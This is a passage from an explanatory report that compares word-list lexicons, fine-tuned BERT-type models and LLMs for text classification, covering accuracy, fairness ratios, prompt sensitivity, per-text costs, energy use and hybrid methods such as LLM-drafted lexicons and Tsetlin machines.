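| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.09 | 0.07 | Under 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.03 | Under 0.01 |

GPT-4o was the most consistent throughout, while the lexicon and BERT were about equal on resilience. The empathy figures are again the weakest evidence. If the quarters came from the same test sentences, each had only about three empathetic ones, so one mistake could greatly change that quarter's AUC.

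Uneven performance matters to anyone who defends individual scores, because people who write in an unusual way may get less accurate scores than the average suggests. It also matters to researchers, because a classifier that works better on conventional headlines than on striking ones could create a false difference in a study of how headlines affect readers.

For fairness between groups, the same paper used the healthcare texts and a ratio known as disparate impact:

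disparate impact = share of the less privileged group that gets a label ÷ share of the more privileged group that gets it

A ratio of 1 means both groups get the label equally often. In the table, the first number in each cell compares the sexes and the second compares nonwhite with white writers.

| Label | LIWC | LSTM | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High anxiety | 0.97 / 0.85 | 1.03 / 0.90 | 1.14 / 0.91 | 1.08 / 0.96 |
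| High trust | 1.12 / 1.06 | 0.97 / 1.09 | 1.00 / 1.08 | 0.97 / 1.02 |
| High numeracy | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.66 | 0.94 / 0.71 |
| High health literacy | 1.13 / 1.04 | 1.15 / 1.15 | 1.08 / 0.93 | 1.02 / 0.99 |
| Average distance from 1 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.09 |

GPT-4o came closest to equal treatment on average, although fine-tuned BERT had a slightly higher AUC on all four labels. The paper calls LIWC the most biased method, which is true for sex but not for race. For race, the LSTM was further from 1 and BERT was about level with LIWC. For anxiety, LIWC treated the sexes more equally than BERT or GPT-4o did.

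All four classifiers gave nonwhite writers the "high numeracy" label only 65% to 71% as often as white writers. The classifiers may share a bias, or the writers' numeracy may really have differed, perhaps because of unequal schooling. The ratio cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a ratio of 1 is not necessarily correct.

### Where rules hold their own

Lexicons have occasionally beaten an LLM without any special advantage. In 2024 Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, reported a test on 2,983 social media posts. The classifiers had to decide whether each post used moral language and, if so, which kind, such as language about loyalty or care. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either of them is low:

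F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.22 |
| LIWC-based classifier | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT with a few examples in the prompt | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT | 0.53 |

Zero-shot ChatGPT lost mainly because it labelled far too many posts as moral. Its odds of doing so were more than ten times those of the human raters. But the model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. GPT-4 averaged 0.34 on the same moral categories in Rathje and colleagues' study, though on different texts. The lexicon's win is therefore mostly of historical interest, but it is still a useful warning against assuming that an LLM can apply a specialised category correctly when given only its name.

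Rules have a more lasting advantage when the text follows a fixed format. Cardiologists record the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, often in a form like "LVEF 35%". A program can look for the abbreviation and read the number after it. In 2012, Jennifer Garvin and colleagues used patterns like this on heart scan reports from American veterans' hospitals. Their program found 98.4% of the reports with an ejection fraction below 40%, with no false alarms. An LLM could hardly improve on that, and the rule can show which number it read. The developers still have to plan for sentences such as "EF was 35% last year and is now 50%".

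### Newer models and unreliable labels

Current LLMs are far more capable than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, and would probably widen the gap with lexicons on texts that depend on irony or indirect wording. They have less room to improve where older models were already nearly perfect, as on the financial news.

However, newer models are not always better at a given task. On English tweets, Rathje and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.685 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.633 for GPT-4 and 0.615 for GPT-4 Turbo. The newer versions more often labeled neutral tweets as positive or negative.

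All these figures also depend on the human labels being right. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* recruited members of the public to label some of the test texts, and the 571 who completed the task properly agreed with the trained annotators only 66% of the time. People who rated themselves as more emotionally intelligent did worse at recognising empathy, apparently because they mistook apologies and thanks for empathy, an error that a lexicon would also produce if it counted "sorry" as empathetic.

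Classifiers perform worse when they are trained on poor labels. A BERT-type model had an AUC of 0.81 when trained on experts' empathy labels, but 0.66 when trained on labels from people with below-median cognitive ability and emotional intelligence. A lexicon with trained weights also depends on its labels, so an organisation may gain more from careful labelling than from switching methods.

### How prompts and model choice change the results

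An LLM's accuracy depends on the wording of its prompt as well as on the model. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* tried five styles of prompt for GPT-4o and reported the best one for each task, which slightly overstates the model's accuracy. For empathy, the AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.94. The best threshold varied even more, from 0.26 for some prompts on financial news to 0.86 for one on empathy. An organisation that used 0.5 would have made avoidable errors, so even a zero-shot classifier needs some labelled examples to set its threshold.

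The same paper found that GPT-4o did slightly better when the prompt told it to act as an expert with "superior cognitive abilities", with its AUC on resilience rising from 0.949 to 0.954. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested similar advice on six open-weight LLMs and four political science tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper article was positive about the economy. Telling the model that it was an expert political scientist sometimes improved its results and sometimes worsened them. Asking it to reason step by step was just as unreliable.

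Each of the four tasks also had a different best model. Size was a poor predictor of performance, since the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 did better than the 70-billion-parameter version. McLaren and colleagues did not test lexicons, but they note that fine-tuned BERT-type models still beat prompted LLMs on many such tasks, including some of theirs.

These choices can change what a study concludes. Suppose a researcher has an LLM label 10,000 speeches as hostile or not, then tests whether one party's speeches are more hostile. One prompt might produce a significant difference and another none. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues repeated labelling tasks from published social science with many models and prompts. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about one in three hypotheses. McLaren and colleagues cite the study's finding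 that small changes to a prompt can make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant.

People who use lexicons can also change their results by changing the word list. Loughran and McDonald found a strong link between negative words and share prices with one list but no link with another, and Jaidka and colleagues reversed a correlation by deleting three words. But anyone with the list can repeat the analysis and see which words produced the result, whereas repeating a language model's analysis requires the same model as well as the prompt.

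McLaren and colleagues recommend settling the instructions first, comparing several models on texts that people have labelled, and reporting any later changes to the prompt. If researchers revise the prompt, they should measure its final accuracy on labelled texts they have not used before. The same procedure works for comparing a lexicon with an LLM. An employer with 1,000 labelled messages, or more if angry ones are rare, could use half to improve the word list, the prompt and both thresholds, and keep the other half for a single final comparison.

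## What each kind of classifier costs to build and run

An employer that tests a lexicon and an LLM on the same labelled messages may find that the LLM makes half as many mistakes. Whether this justifies its fees depends on the number of messages, the price of a mistake and the staff time each classifier takes up. The total cost over a year is

total = B + V + N × c + M + E

B is the cost of building the classifier, V the cost of validating it on labelled texts, N the number of texts, c the cost of scoring one text, M the cost of maintenance and E the cost of errors. False alarms and missed cases usually have different prices, so

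E = N × (f × a + m × b)

Here f is the share of all texts that cause a false alarm, a is the cost of a false alarm, m is the share of all texts that are missed cases, and b is the cost of a miss. The error terms depend on accuracy. Among the other terms, the main expense differs by type of classifier.

| | Lexicon | Fine-tuned BERT-type model | Local LLM | Hosted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Expert hours to choose and check words | Labelled examples | Setting up a server, writing a prompt | Writing a prompt |
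| Validation | Labelled test texts | Labelled test texts | Labelled test texts, again for each new prompt | Labelled test texts, again for each new prompt or model |
| Scoring | Almost nothing | Processor time | Graphics chip time | A fee per token |
| Maintenance | Adding words, removing false matches | New labels and retraining | Server upkeep | Checking for silent changes, replacing retired models |

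### Fees for 10 million texts

Suppose a company uses a hosted LLM to score 10 million customer messages a year. Each request contains 500 input tokens, 100 for the instructions and 400 for the message. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates a token to roughly 0.75 English words, so each message is about 300 words long. The company therefore pays for 5 billion input tokens a year, plus the output tokens.

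The table uses the newest list prices, from October and November 2026. The lowest are for GPT-6 Luna, listed in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the highest are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which cost the same. The third column assumes that the model outputs only a five-token label, and the last column adds 200 tokens of reasoning.

| Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Label only | With reasoning |
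|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $525 | $1,525 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $5,250 | $15,250 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $10,500 | $30,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $21,000 | $61,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $42,000 | $122,000 |

All of these models charge five times as much for output as for input, so 200 tokens of reasoning almost triple the bill. Google also counts reasoning tokens as output. On its rate card for ChatGPT plans, OpenAI generally charges the same rate per token at every reasoning level, so a higher level costs more only if the model generates more tokens. A company can't know in advance how many tokens a model will generate, but it can measure this on a few hundred messages.

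The company could halve most of these bills by accepting slower processing. Anthropic and Google take 50% off requests sent in batches, and OpenAI has half-price tiers too. Restricting where the provider processes the text costs more. OpenAI adds 10% for its regional endpoints on recent models, and Anthropic adds 10% for processing only in the United States. Google offers some models free, but it uses what free users submit to improve its products, which rules out the free tier for most personal text.

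Prices also change faster than most budgets. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 and $6 per million tokens. At those prices, the company's label-only bill would have been $5,300. On July 30 OpenAI cut the price by 80%, which would have reduced the bill to $1,060, and GPT-6 Luna has since halved that. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Prices can also rise. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon would double in price on December 1, to $4 and $20.

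### BERT-type models against prompted LLMs

Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, measured accuracy, speed and price together. The study used four public English datasets:

- IMDB: film reviews, positive or negative, with 25,000 training texts and 12,500 test texts
- SST-2: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, with 47,144 and 10,103
- AG News: news articles on four topics, with 120,000 and 3,800
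- DBPedia: short descriptions of things in 14 classes, such as companies and plants, with 560,000 and 7,000

Valdes Gonzalez fine-tuned three BERT-type models on the training texts and ran each on a rented server with two virtual processors. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received either no examples or one per class. Each cell below gives the macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across classes, in percent), the median time per text in milliseconds and the price per million texts in January 2026.

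| | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.4 / 480 / $25 | 94.4 / 147 / $8 | 94.4 / 197 / $10 | 99.4 / 203 / $11 |
| DistilBERT, a smaller BERT | 92.7 / 235 / $12 | 93.5 / 98 / $5 | 94.1 / 108 / $6 | 99.4 / 133 / $7 |
| RoBERTa | 94.8 / 622 / $33 | 93.6 / 133 / $7 | 94.6 / 189 / $10 | 99.3 / 206 / $11 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96.1 / 345 / $843 | 87.0 / 377 / $192 | 87.9 / 411 / $276 | 96.1 / 406 / $463 |
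| GPT-4o, examples | 96.2 / 395 / $1,538 | 90.5 / 326 / $387 | 89.7 / 332 / $904 | 97.1 / 417 / $1,903 |
| Claude, no examples | 96.5 / 1,313 / $1,175 | 91.8 / 1,394 / $327 | 91.4 / 1,435 / $441 | 98.8 / 1,128 / $752 |
| Claude, examples | 96.5 / 1,315 / $2,120 | 94.4 / 1,109 / $600 | 90.6 / 1,003 / $1,272 | 98.4 / 1,127 / $2,702 |

The fine-tuned models matched or beat the LLMs on everything except the long film reviews, at a small fraction of the cost. Adding examples to the prompt always increased the cost, and it made Claude slightly worse on AG News and DBPedia.

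The largest speed difference in the table is about 14-fold, and GPT-4o was faster than BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB. The BERT-type models' advantage is smaller than the one to two orders of magnitude given in the abstract. However, the hosted models' response times were less predictable. On AG News, the slowest 1% of Claude's requests with examples took at least 5.8 seconds.

Valdes Gonzalez also ranked the models by dividing F1 by cost and applying a penalty for slowness. DistilBERT ranked first every time, but the formula gives too little weight to accuracy. On the film reviews, a program that guessed at random for $1 per million texts would have beaten all seven models. The cost per error avoided is more useful. On IMDB, GPT-4o without examples made about 12,700 fewer errors per million reviews than RoBERTa and cost $810 more, or about six cents per error avoided, which many organisations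 would gladly pay.

Prices have fallen sharply since the study, which argues only that moderate cuts would be unlikely to reverse its conclusions. GPT-6 Luna's input price is 96% below GPT-4o's in the study. With the same number of tokens, Luna would cost about $34 per million IMDB reviews and $8 per million SST-2 sentences, almost exactly what RoBERTa and BERT cost. Luna and the other current models would still need to be tested for accuracy on these datasets.

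The prices also leave out the cost of training. The computing is cheap, since one pass through the training texts took between two and 53 minutes on a data-centre graphics chip. Labelling the texts is the main expense. An organisation that labelled 25,000 reviews itself, at 30 seconds each, would spend 208 hours on it.

### Speed and energy on the organisation's own machines

A simple word counter might take a millisecond per message, so one office computer could score the company's 10 million messages in under three hours, using about a cent's worth of electricity.

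At the speed Valdes Gonzalez measured on IMDB, BERT would take 56 days on one small server and cost about $254. Twenty such servers would cost the same in total and finish in under three days. The graphics chip in the study trained BERT on 49 reviews a second. Scoring takes about a third of the arithmetic of training, so the chip could probably score around 150 reviews a second and finish in 19 hours. The company's messages are somewhat longer than the reviews, which would add to these times.

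A local LLM needs a graphics chip to process this volume of text. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token, so a recent data-centre chip could plausibly handle 20,000 input tokens a second. At that speed, a chip rented for $3 an hour would process 5 billion tokens in 69 hours, at a cost of $208. A 70-billion-parameter model would cost about nine times as much. If the company instead bought a $30,000 server that lasted three years, it would pay $10,000 a year even if it used the server for only three days a year. Renting avoids paying for idle time but sends the text to another company. Making answers repeatable also raises the cost, because the fix from Thinking Machines slows the software down.

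Energy use follows the same order. In *Power Hungry Processing* (2024), Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell measured the electricity that 88 models used on identical hardware. Models fine-tuned for text classification averaged 0.002 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 texts, which would be 20 kilowatt-hours for the company's ten million messages. On sentiment classification, the 7-billion-parameter LLM BLOOMz produced about 15 times as much carbon dioxide per text as a fine-tuned BERT. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini app, which runs on a large hosted model, used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. At that rate, ten million prompts would use 2,400 kilowatt-hours.

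Google's energy figure is probably too high for a one-word label, because chat answers are much longer, but a model that reasons at length could exceed it. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $3 for the fine-tuned model and $360 for the prompts. The difference matters more for an organisation's emissions than for its budget.

### Staff hours

A lexicon can be the most expensive choice in its first year, even though it scores 10 million messages for a cent. If specialists spend three minutes finding, discussing and checking each of 3,000 phrases, the list takes 150 hours. A BERT-type model might need 4,000 labelled examples at 30 seconds each and 50 hours of a developer's time. The budget below uses these figures and assumes staff cost $60 an hour. It allows 50 hours to set up a local LLM, 20 to write and revise the prompt for a hosted one, and 20 to validate each classifier.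 It also allows 20 hours a year to maintain the hosted LLM and 40 for each of the others.

| | Building | Validation | Scoring | Maintenance | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-made lexicon | $9,000 | $1,200 | Under $1 | $2,400 | $12,600 |
| BERT-type model | $5,000 | $1,200 | $250 | $2,400 | $8,850 |
| Local LLM, 8 billion parameters | $3,000 | $1,200 | $210 | $2,400 | $6,810 |
| Hosted LLM at $0.10 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $525 | $1,200 | $4,125 |
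| Hosted LLM at $8 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $42,000 | $1,200 | $45,600 |

Different assumptions could easily change the order of the first four. A free lexicon like VADER avoids the $9,000 expense, but its errors may cost more than it saves. If prices stay the same, the lexicon costs only $2,400 a year in later years, while the expensive LLM still costs over $43,000 a year.

Maintenance is hard to skip for any of these classifiers. Someone has to add new slang to a lexicon and look for words like "critical" that cause false matches. A BERT-type model needs new labels when customers start writing about new products. With a hosted LLM, the monthly check for silent changes costs about $14 a year in fees, since sending 300 messages 12 times uses 1.8 million tokens at $8 per million. But when the provider retires the model, staff have to validate its replacement. Fine-tuning a hosted model increases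 this dependence on the provider. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and will keep existing fine-tuned models running only until it retires the models they came from.

### A new tool for every task

The budget covers one task. To detect refund requests as well, the company would need another word list or another set of labels, but with an LLM it would need only another prompt. At the hours assumed above, building ten categories would cost $90,000 with lexicons and $12,000 with prompts.

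*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in software that analyses companies' privacy policies. Researchers had built separate programs to find contradictions in a policy, check it against the GDPR and summarise what data companies collect, some using written rules and patterns and others using trained models. The team found 27 such tools in papers from 2018 to 2023, but only six ran on the team's laptop and accepted the policies being tested. The team compared these six with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the policies of ten popular apps, giving the language models a short and a detailed prompt for each task.

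The LLMs usually did better, even though nobody had trained them for these tasks. The AutoCompliance tool had an F1 of 48% when checking policies against one article of the GDPR, while the LLMs scored 85% to 94%. The Poligraph tool scored 67% when summarising data practices, and the LLMs scored 81% to 88%. But Poligraph's precision, 98%, was higher than any LLM's.

The lexicon-based tools cost nothing per policy once they were running, whereas the LLM experiments cost about $350. The ten policies contain 52,601 words, or about 70,000 tokens, so inputting them all once would cost 56 cents even at $8 per million tokens. The $350 covered every combination of model, prompt and task, along with repeat experiments and the models' output. An organisation that is still choosing a prompt should expect to pay to process the same texts many times.

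Checking the results can cost more than producing them. In the search for contradictions, PolicyLint flagged five pairs of statements, all wrongly. The LLMs flagged 120, of which 18 were real. If a lawyer's assistant took ten minutes to dismiss each of the 102 false alarms, the work would take 17 hours and cost $1,020 at $60 an hour. A better prompt reduced the number of false alarms. GPT-5.2 flagged 44 contradictions with the short prompt, four of them real, and 19 with a prompt that precisely defined a contradiction, five of them real.

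Aryal and colleagues found the LLMs' results easier to validate, because they could ask for the sentence behind each finding. When a non-LLM tool failed, they could often trace the failure to a particular rule or component, which they could not do with an LLM. Failures that can be traced are cheaper to repair, but only if the organisation still employs someone who understands the rules.

### When extra errors cost more than the fees

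Suppose that the company already has a lexicon that mislabels 10% of messages, and that a hosted LLM would mislabel 5%. Let d be the difference in error rates (0.05), c the fee per message and F the staff cost of introducing the LLM, which is $3,600 in the budget above. If both kinds of error cost the same amount k, the LLM is cheaper when N × d × k exceeds N × c + F. The break-even price of an error is therefore

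k = c ÷ d + F ÷ (N × d)

| Messages a year | LLM at $0.10 | LLM at $8 | LLM at $8, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $7.20 | $7.28 | $7.44 |
| 100,000 | $0.72 | $0.80 | $0.96 |
| 1 million | $0.07 | $0.16 | $0.32 |
| 10 million | $0.01 | $0.09 | $0.25 |

An LLM's fees and the cost of a lexicon's extra errors both grow in proportion to the number of messages, so high volume doesn't give the lexicon the advantage people often assume. It only spreads the cost of switching to an LLM over more messages. With 10,000 messages, staff time makes up almost all of the break-even cost per error, and the choice of LLM hardly matters. With 10 million, switching to even the most expensive LLM saves money if an error costs the company more than 25 cents, and two minutes of a reviewer's time already costs $2.

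High volume favours a lexicon if the company has to build one from scratch. The lexicon then costs $9,000 more in staff time than the LLM, but its fees are lower. If the two were equally accurate, the savings in fees would cover the extra staff cost after about 2.1 million messages against the $8 model and about 171 million against GPT-6 Luna.

The break-even price also depends on the difference in accuracy. If the LLM's error rate were only half a percentage point lower than the lexicon's, every figure in the table would be ten times as high. If the lexicon made fewer errors than the LLM, as it might on texts with a fixed format, there would be no break-even price.

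False alarms can account for most of the cost when true cases are rare. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million messages are angry, and that the lexicon flags 3% of the calm ones while the LLM flags 1%. The lexicon then produces 198,000 more false alarms than the LLM. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 6,600 hours and costs $396,000, over nine times the $42,000 in fees for the expensive LLM without reasoning. Before paying for an LLM, the company should check what causes the false alarms. If a single word like "critical" causes 60,000 of them, removing it would save $120,000 for perhaps an hour's work, as long as the lexicon would miss few angry messages without it.

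A crisis line can't sensibly put a price on missing someone in danger, but it can choose the recall it needs, set each classifier's threshold to reach it, and compare the classifiers' fees and the time volunteers spend on false alarms. In other cases, an organisation's errors mostly harm someone else. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant may lose almost nothing if other applicants are just as good, while the rejected applicant loses a job. If the employer counts only its own costs, the formula will favour the cheaper classifier however many good applicants it turns away.

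## Combining lexicons with language models

An organisation can use a word list and a language model together. If the model only helps to build the list, the organisation can still recompute each score, keep the text on one machine and score it for almost nothing. If the model has to read each new text, the organisation still has to decide where to run it, pay for it and defend its output.

### Models that help to build a lexicon

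Specialists' time is the main cost of a purpose-made lexicon, and an LLM can reduce it by supplying a first draft. The Suicide Risk Lexicon, which narrowly beat GPT-4o on Reddit posts, began this way. According to *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models*, GPT-4 Turbo drafted entries for 49 known risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. PyPI's *construct-tracker* page describes the software, and an earlier version of the paper by Low and colleagues describes the scoring:

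1. The researchers name a construct. They can add a definition, examples and a field such as psychology, so that "depression" doesn't produce words about geology.
2. The software asks an LLM for "many single words and some short phrases".
3. Clinicians rate how typical each entry is of the construct. "Anorexia" is very typical of eating disorders, "didn't eat much" less so.
4. A program counts exact matches in a text and divides by the number of words.
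5. Logistic regression learns a weight for each count from labelled examples.

The LLM is used only in step 2, so anyone with the list and the weights can recompute a score. The software also records the model, settings and prompt used to generate each batch of entries, so an auditor can find out where an entry came from, but not why the model generated it.

A list on PyPI that GPT-4o produced for "insight" includes "clarity" and "wisdom", but also "apprehension", which usually means worry, and "perspicacity", which hardly anyone would write in a text message. Reviewers can easily delete a bad entry, but they are less likely to notice that the draft lacks slang people use. The Sahar team found such phrases by reading real chats. As a further check, two experts separately sorted sentences from 50 chats into the lexicon's categories. Levi-Belz and colleagues report a kappa of 0.811 for the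 experts' agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

A sensible compromise is to start with an LLM's draft and add phrases from real texts. If this cut the specialists' time from three minutes per phrase to one, a list of 3,000 phrases would cost $3,000 instead of $9,000. The result would still match words literally and ignore their context, like any other lexicon.

The entries in the XLex lexicon come from a trained model's behaviour, not from asking a model for words. To build it, Rizinski, Peshov and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis in Finance*, started with a transformer, the same type of neural network as BERT, trained to score the sentiment of financial texts. They used SHAP to give each word a share of the score, collected positive and negative words in separate sets, and merged the sets into a lexicon. People can use the lexicon alone or add it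 to Loughran and McDonald's list.

On general financial texts, XLex was 43 percentage points more accurate than Loughran and McDonald's list, and the two lists combined were 45 points more accurate than Loughran and McDonald's alone. The older list was therefore right at most 55% of the time. It includes only words that appeared at least 50 times in company filings, and Rizinski and colleagues note that this leaves many sentences with no matching words. Much of the gain may come simply from finding matches in those sentences.

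XLex loses the context that made the transformer accurate. In the invented "not good" example, "good" had a Shapley value of +0.1, but on its own it raised the score by 0.8. A lexicon can store only one weight for each word. A clerk can recompute an XLex score, but can explain why a word is negative only by saying that a neural network treated it that way in certain sentences. A person should therefore review the list before it is used to make decisions about individuals.

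### Rules learned from an LLM's examples

A Tsetlin machine learns rules such as "parliament AND election" instead of a weight for each word. Such a rule, called a clause, matches a text that contains all its words. Clauses in the standard version can also require certain words to be absent. Each clause votes for or against a class, and the class with the highest total wins:

class score = votes from matching clauses for the class − votes from matching clauses against it

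During training, the machine keeps a counter for every word that a clause might include. The counter moves up or down depending on whether the word helps with the examples, and the clause includes the word while the counter is above its halfway point. People can read the finished clauses, but a clause that includes "negotiation" won't match a text that says "talks" instead.

Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, used GPT-4o to supply these missing associations:

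1. GPT-4o splits each class into narrower reasons, such as "positive due to plot".
2. For each reason, it generates 200 sample texts: 50 short, typical ones, 50 with different sentence structures and 100 with new wording.
3. A simplified Tsetlin machine learns clauses from these samples. The program keeps the words with the highest counters, such as "story", "twist" and "engaging".
4. When a real text matches a reason's clauses, the program adds that reason's words to the text's own.
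5. A standard Tsetlin machine learns its rules from these longer lists of words.

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the cancer abstracts, where the measure is F1.

| Texts | Plain Tsetlin machine | With GPT-4o's help | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, four topics | 88.3 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 84.6 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
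| IMDB film reviews | 90.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| SST-2, single sentences from reviews | 75.6 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Cancer research abstracts | 77.4 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

The new method came close to BERT except on SST-2, where it was almost nine points behind. Short sentences contain few words to match, and their sentiment often depends on how the words combine. The figures for BERT and the plain Tsetlin machine come from earlier papers, so small differences may reflect different set-ups. Gao and colleagues also did not test the steps separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

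No LLM processes the text at scoring time, and a person could recompute the votes by hand, given enough time. But the explanation may include words that the writer never used. In one example, a reviewer wrote "A crazy ride with a twisted ending." The program dropped "crazy" and "twisted" as too rare, added words including "plot", "twist" and "engaging", and rated the review positive because of the clause "plot AND twist AND ending". Anyone explaining this rating honestly would have to tell the reviewer that the program had added "plot" and "twist".

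In a more worrying example, the program added "immune" and "suppression" to "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" and classed the text as being about how cancer evades the immune system. Gao and colleagues present this as a corrected error, and the topic label may well be right. But if a clinic were looking for patients with a symptom, the same step would turn a denial of the symptom into evidence for it. The simplified machine can't use the absence of a word as a condition, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well it handles negation.

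### Matching meanings instead of exact words

Construct-text similarity keeps the word list but lets a neural network decide how closely a text resembles it. The network turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

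For the two short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. In the version that Low and colleagues tested, the program splits a text into clauses, compares each clause with each lexicon entry and keeps the highest result:

score = max cos(clause, entry)

They illustrate this with their invented lonely message and three entries, "lonely", "alone" and "no one talks to me".

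| Clause in the message | Highest similarity to any entry |
|---|---|
| I've been feeling all alone | 0.77 |
| I go to therapy | 0.31 |
| it's useless | 0.22 |
| no one cares about me | 0.71 |
| I want out | 0.38 |

The loneliness score is 0.77. The method also detects "no one cares about me" from its close similarity to "no one talks to me", whereas an ordinary lexicon would not match the two phrases. It needs no labelled examples and runs on an ordinary processor, so the text can stay on the organisation's own computer. On Crisis Text Line conversations, its average AUC was 0.82, the same as that of LIWC with weights trained on 4,000 examples.

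A reviewer can see which clause and entry produced the score and judge whether they mean the same thing. But nobody can explain in the same way why their similarity is 0.77 rather than 0.6, because the embeddings come from a black box. The method also handles context poorly, so "I'm not lonely" could still score highly for loneliness. Low and colleagues rescaled the similarities to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If the lowest and highest were 0.2 and 0.9, a similarity of 0.77 would become 0.81. To check a score, an auditor would need those two values as well as the text.

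In a further test, they computed a similarity score for every risk factor in the lexicon and used decision trees to identify conversations that had led to a call to the emergency services. The trees relied more on depressed mood than on active suicidal thoughts, whereas *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models* had found active thoughts to be the stronger sign of imminent risk. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the trees' importance measure doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. Language about depressed mood may have been useful because it indicated that an emergency was less likely, as it did in the Sahar study. To understand a score, a reader therefore needs to know which way each feature moved it as well as what the feature is called.

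Other hybrids include a model's numerical outputs directly in a weighted sum. In *LinguaSynth*, Zhang and Mo (2025) combined word scores, grammar, names and embeddings in a logistic regression to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and called the result fully interpretable. Accuracy rose from 82.2% with words alone to 84.5% with embeddings. Adding grammar and names without embeddings gave 82.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the embeddings, 600 numbers that have weights but no meaning a person could explain in a letter.

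### Yes-or-no questions that an LLM answers

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses an LLM both to write the features and to detect them. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a news story contains sports terms. It then marks each feature as 1 or 0 for every text, and logistic regression learns a weight for each feature. The program gives Claude a list of which features helped and which texts the classifier got wrong. Claude keeps the useful features and replaces others, and the program accepts the new set only if it performs better. Most of the improvement came in the first few accepted sets.

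The table shows accuracy in percent on three tasks: sorting news into four topics, sorting online comments into seven emotions, and predicting who will have trouble repaying a loan.

| Method | News | Emotions | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts | 80.0 | 31.3 | 62.3 |
| Claude's first ten features | 82.7 | 34.7 | 65.3 |
| Features after repeated revision | 81.3 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
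| Claude chooses the label directly | 89.7 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

The evidence for text is weak. Each test used only 100 examples, so the revised features' lead on emotions was only about two comments. On news, they were clearly worse than asking Claude for the label. The largest gain came on credit records, which are tables of figures written out as text. The revised features for these records were thresholds, such as whether a person's revolving debt was above 40. Ordinary code could check these thresholds without an LLM and without mistakes.

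When Claude chose the credit labels directly, it called 81% of applicants risky, although only half were. Butler and colleagues say the readable features made this bias visible, but counting the labels for each group would have revealed it in any classifier.

An LLM still has to judge every feature for every text, so part of the process remains a black box. Suppose a company scores messages for anger with three features. The starting value is −2.0, and the weights are +3.0 for hostile language, +2.5 for blaming a person and +0.4 for demanding urgent action. The engineer's message about the "critical" server fault demands urgent action but has neither of the other features, so the total is −1.6 and the probability of anger is 17%. If the LLM wrongly detects hostile language, the total rises to +1.4 and the probability to 80%.

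The engineer could see that answer and dispute it. This is an advantage over a self-explanation, because the ten answers determine the score. But the answers may change between runs, and errors add up. If an LLM is right about each feature 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all ten answers will be right for only about 60% of texts. Butler and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of the answers separately from that of the final label. Every text also has to go to an LLM, so this method costs at least as much per text as asking for a label and raises the same privacy questions.

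### Using a lexicon and an LLM on the same messages

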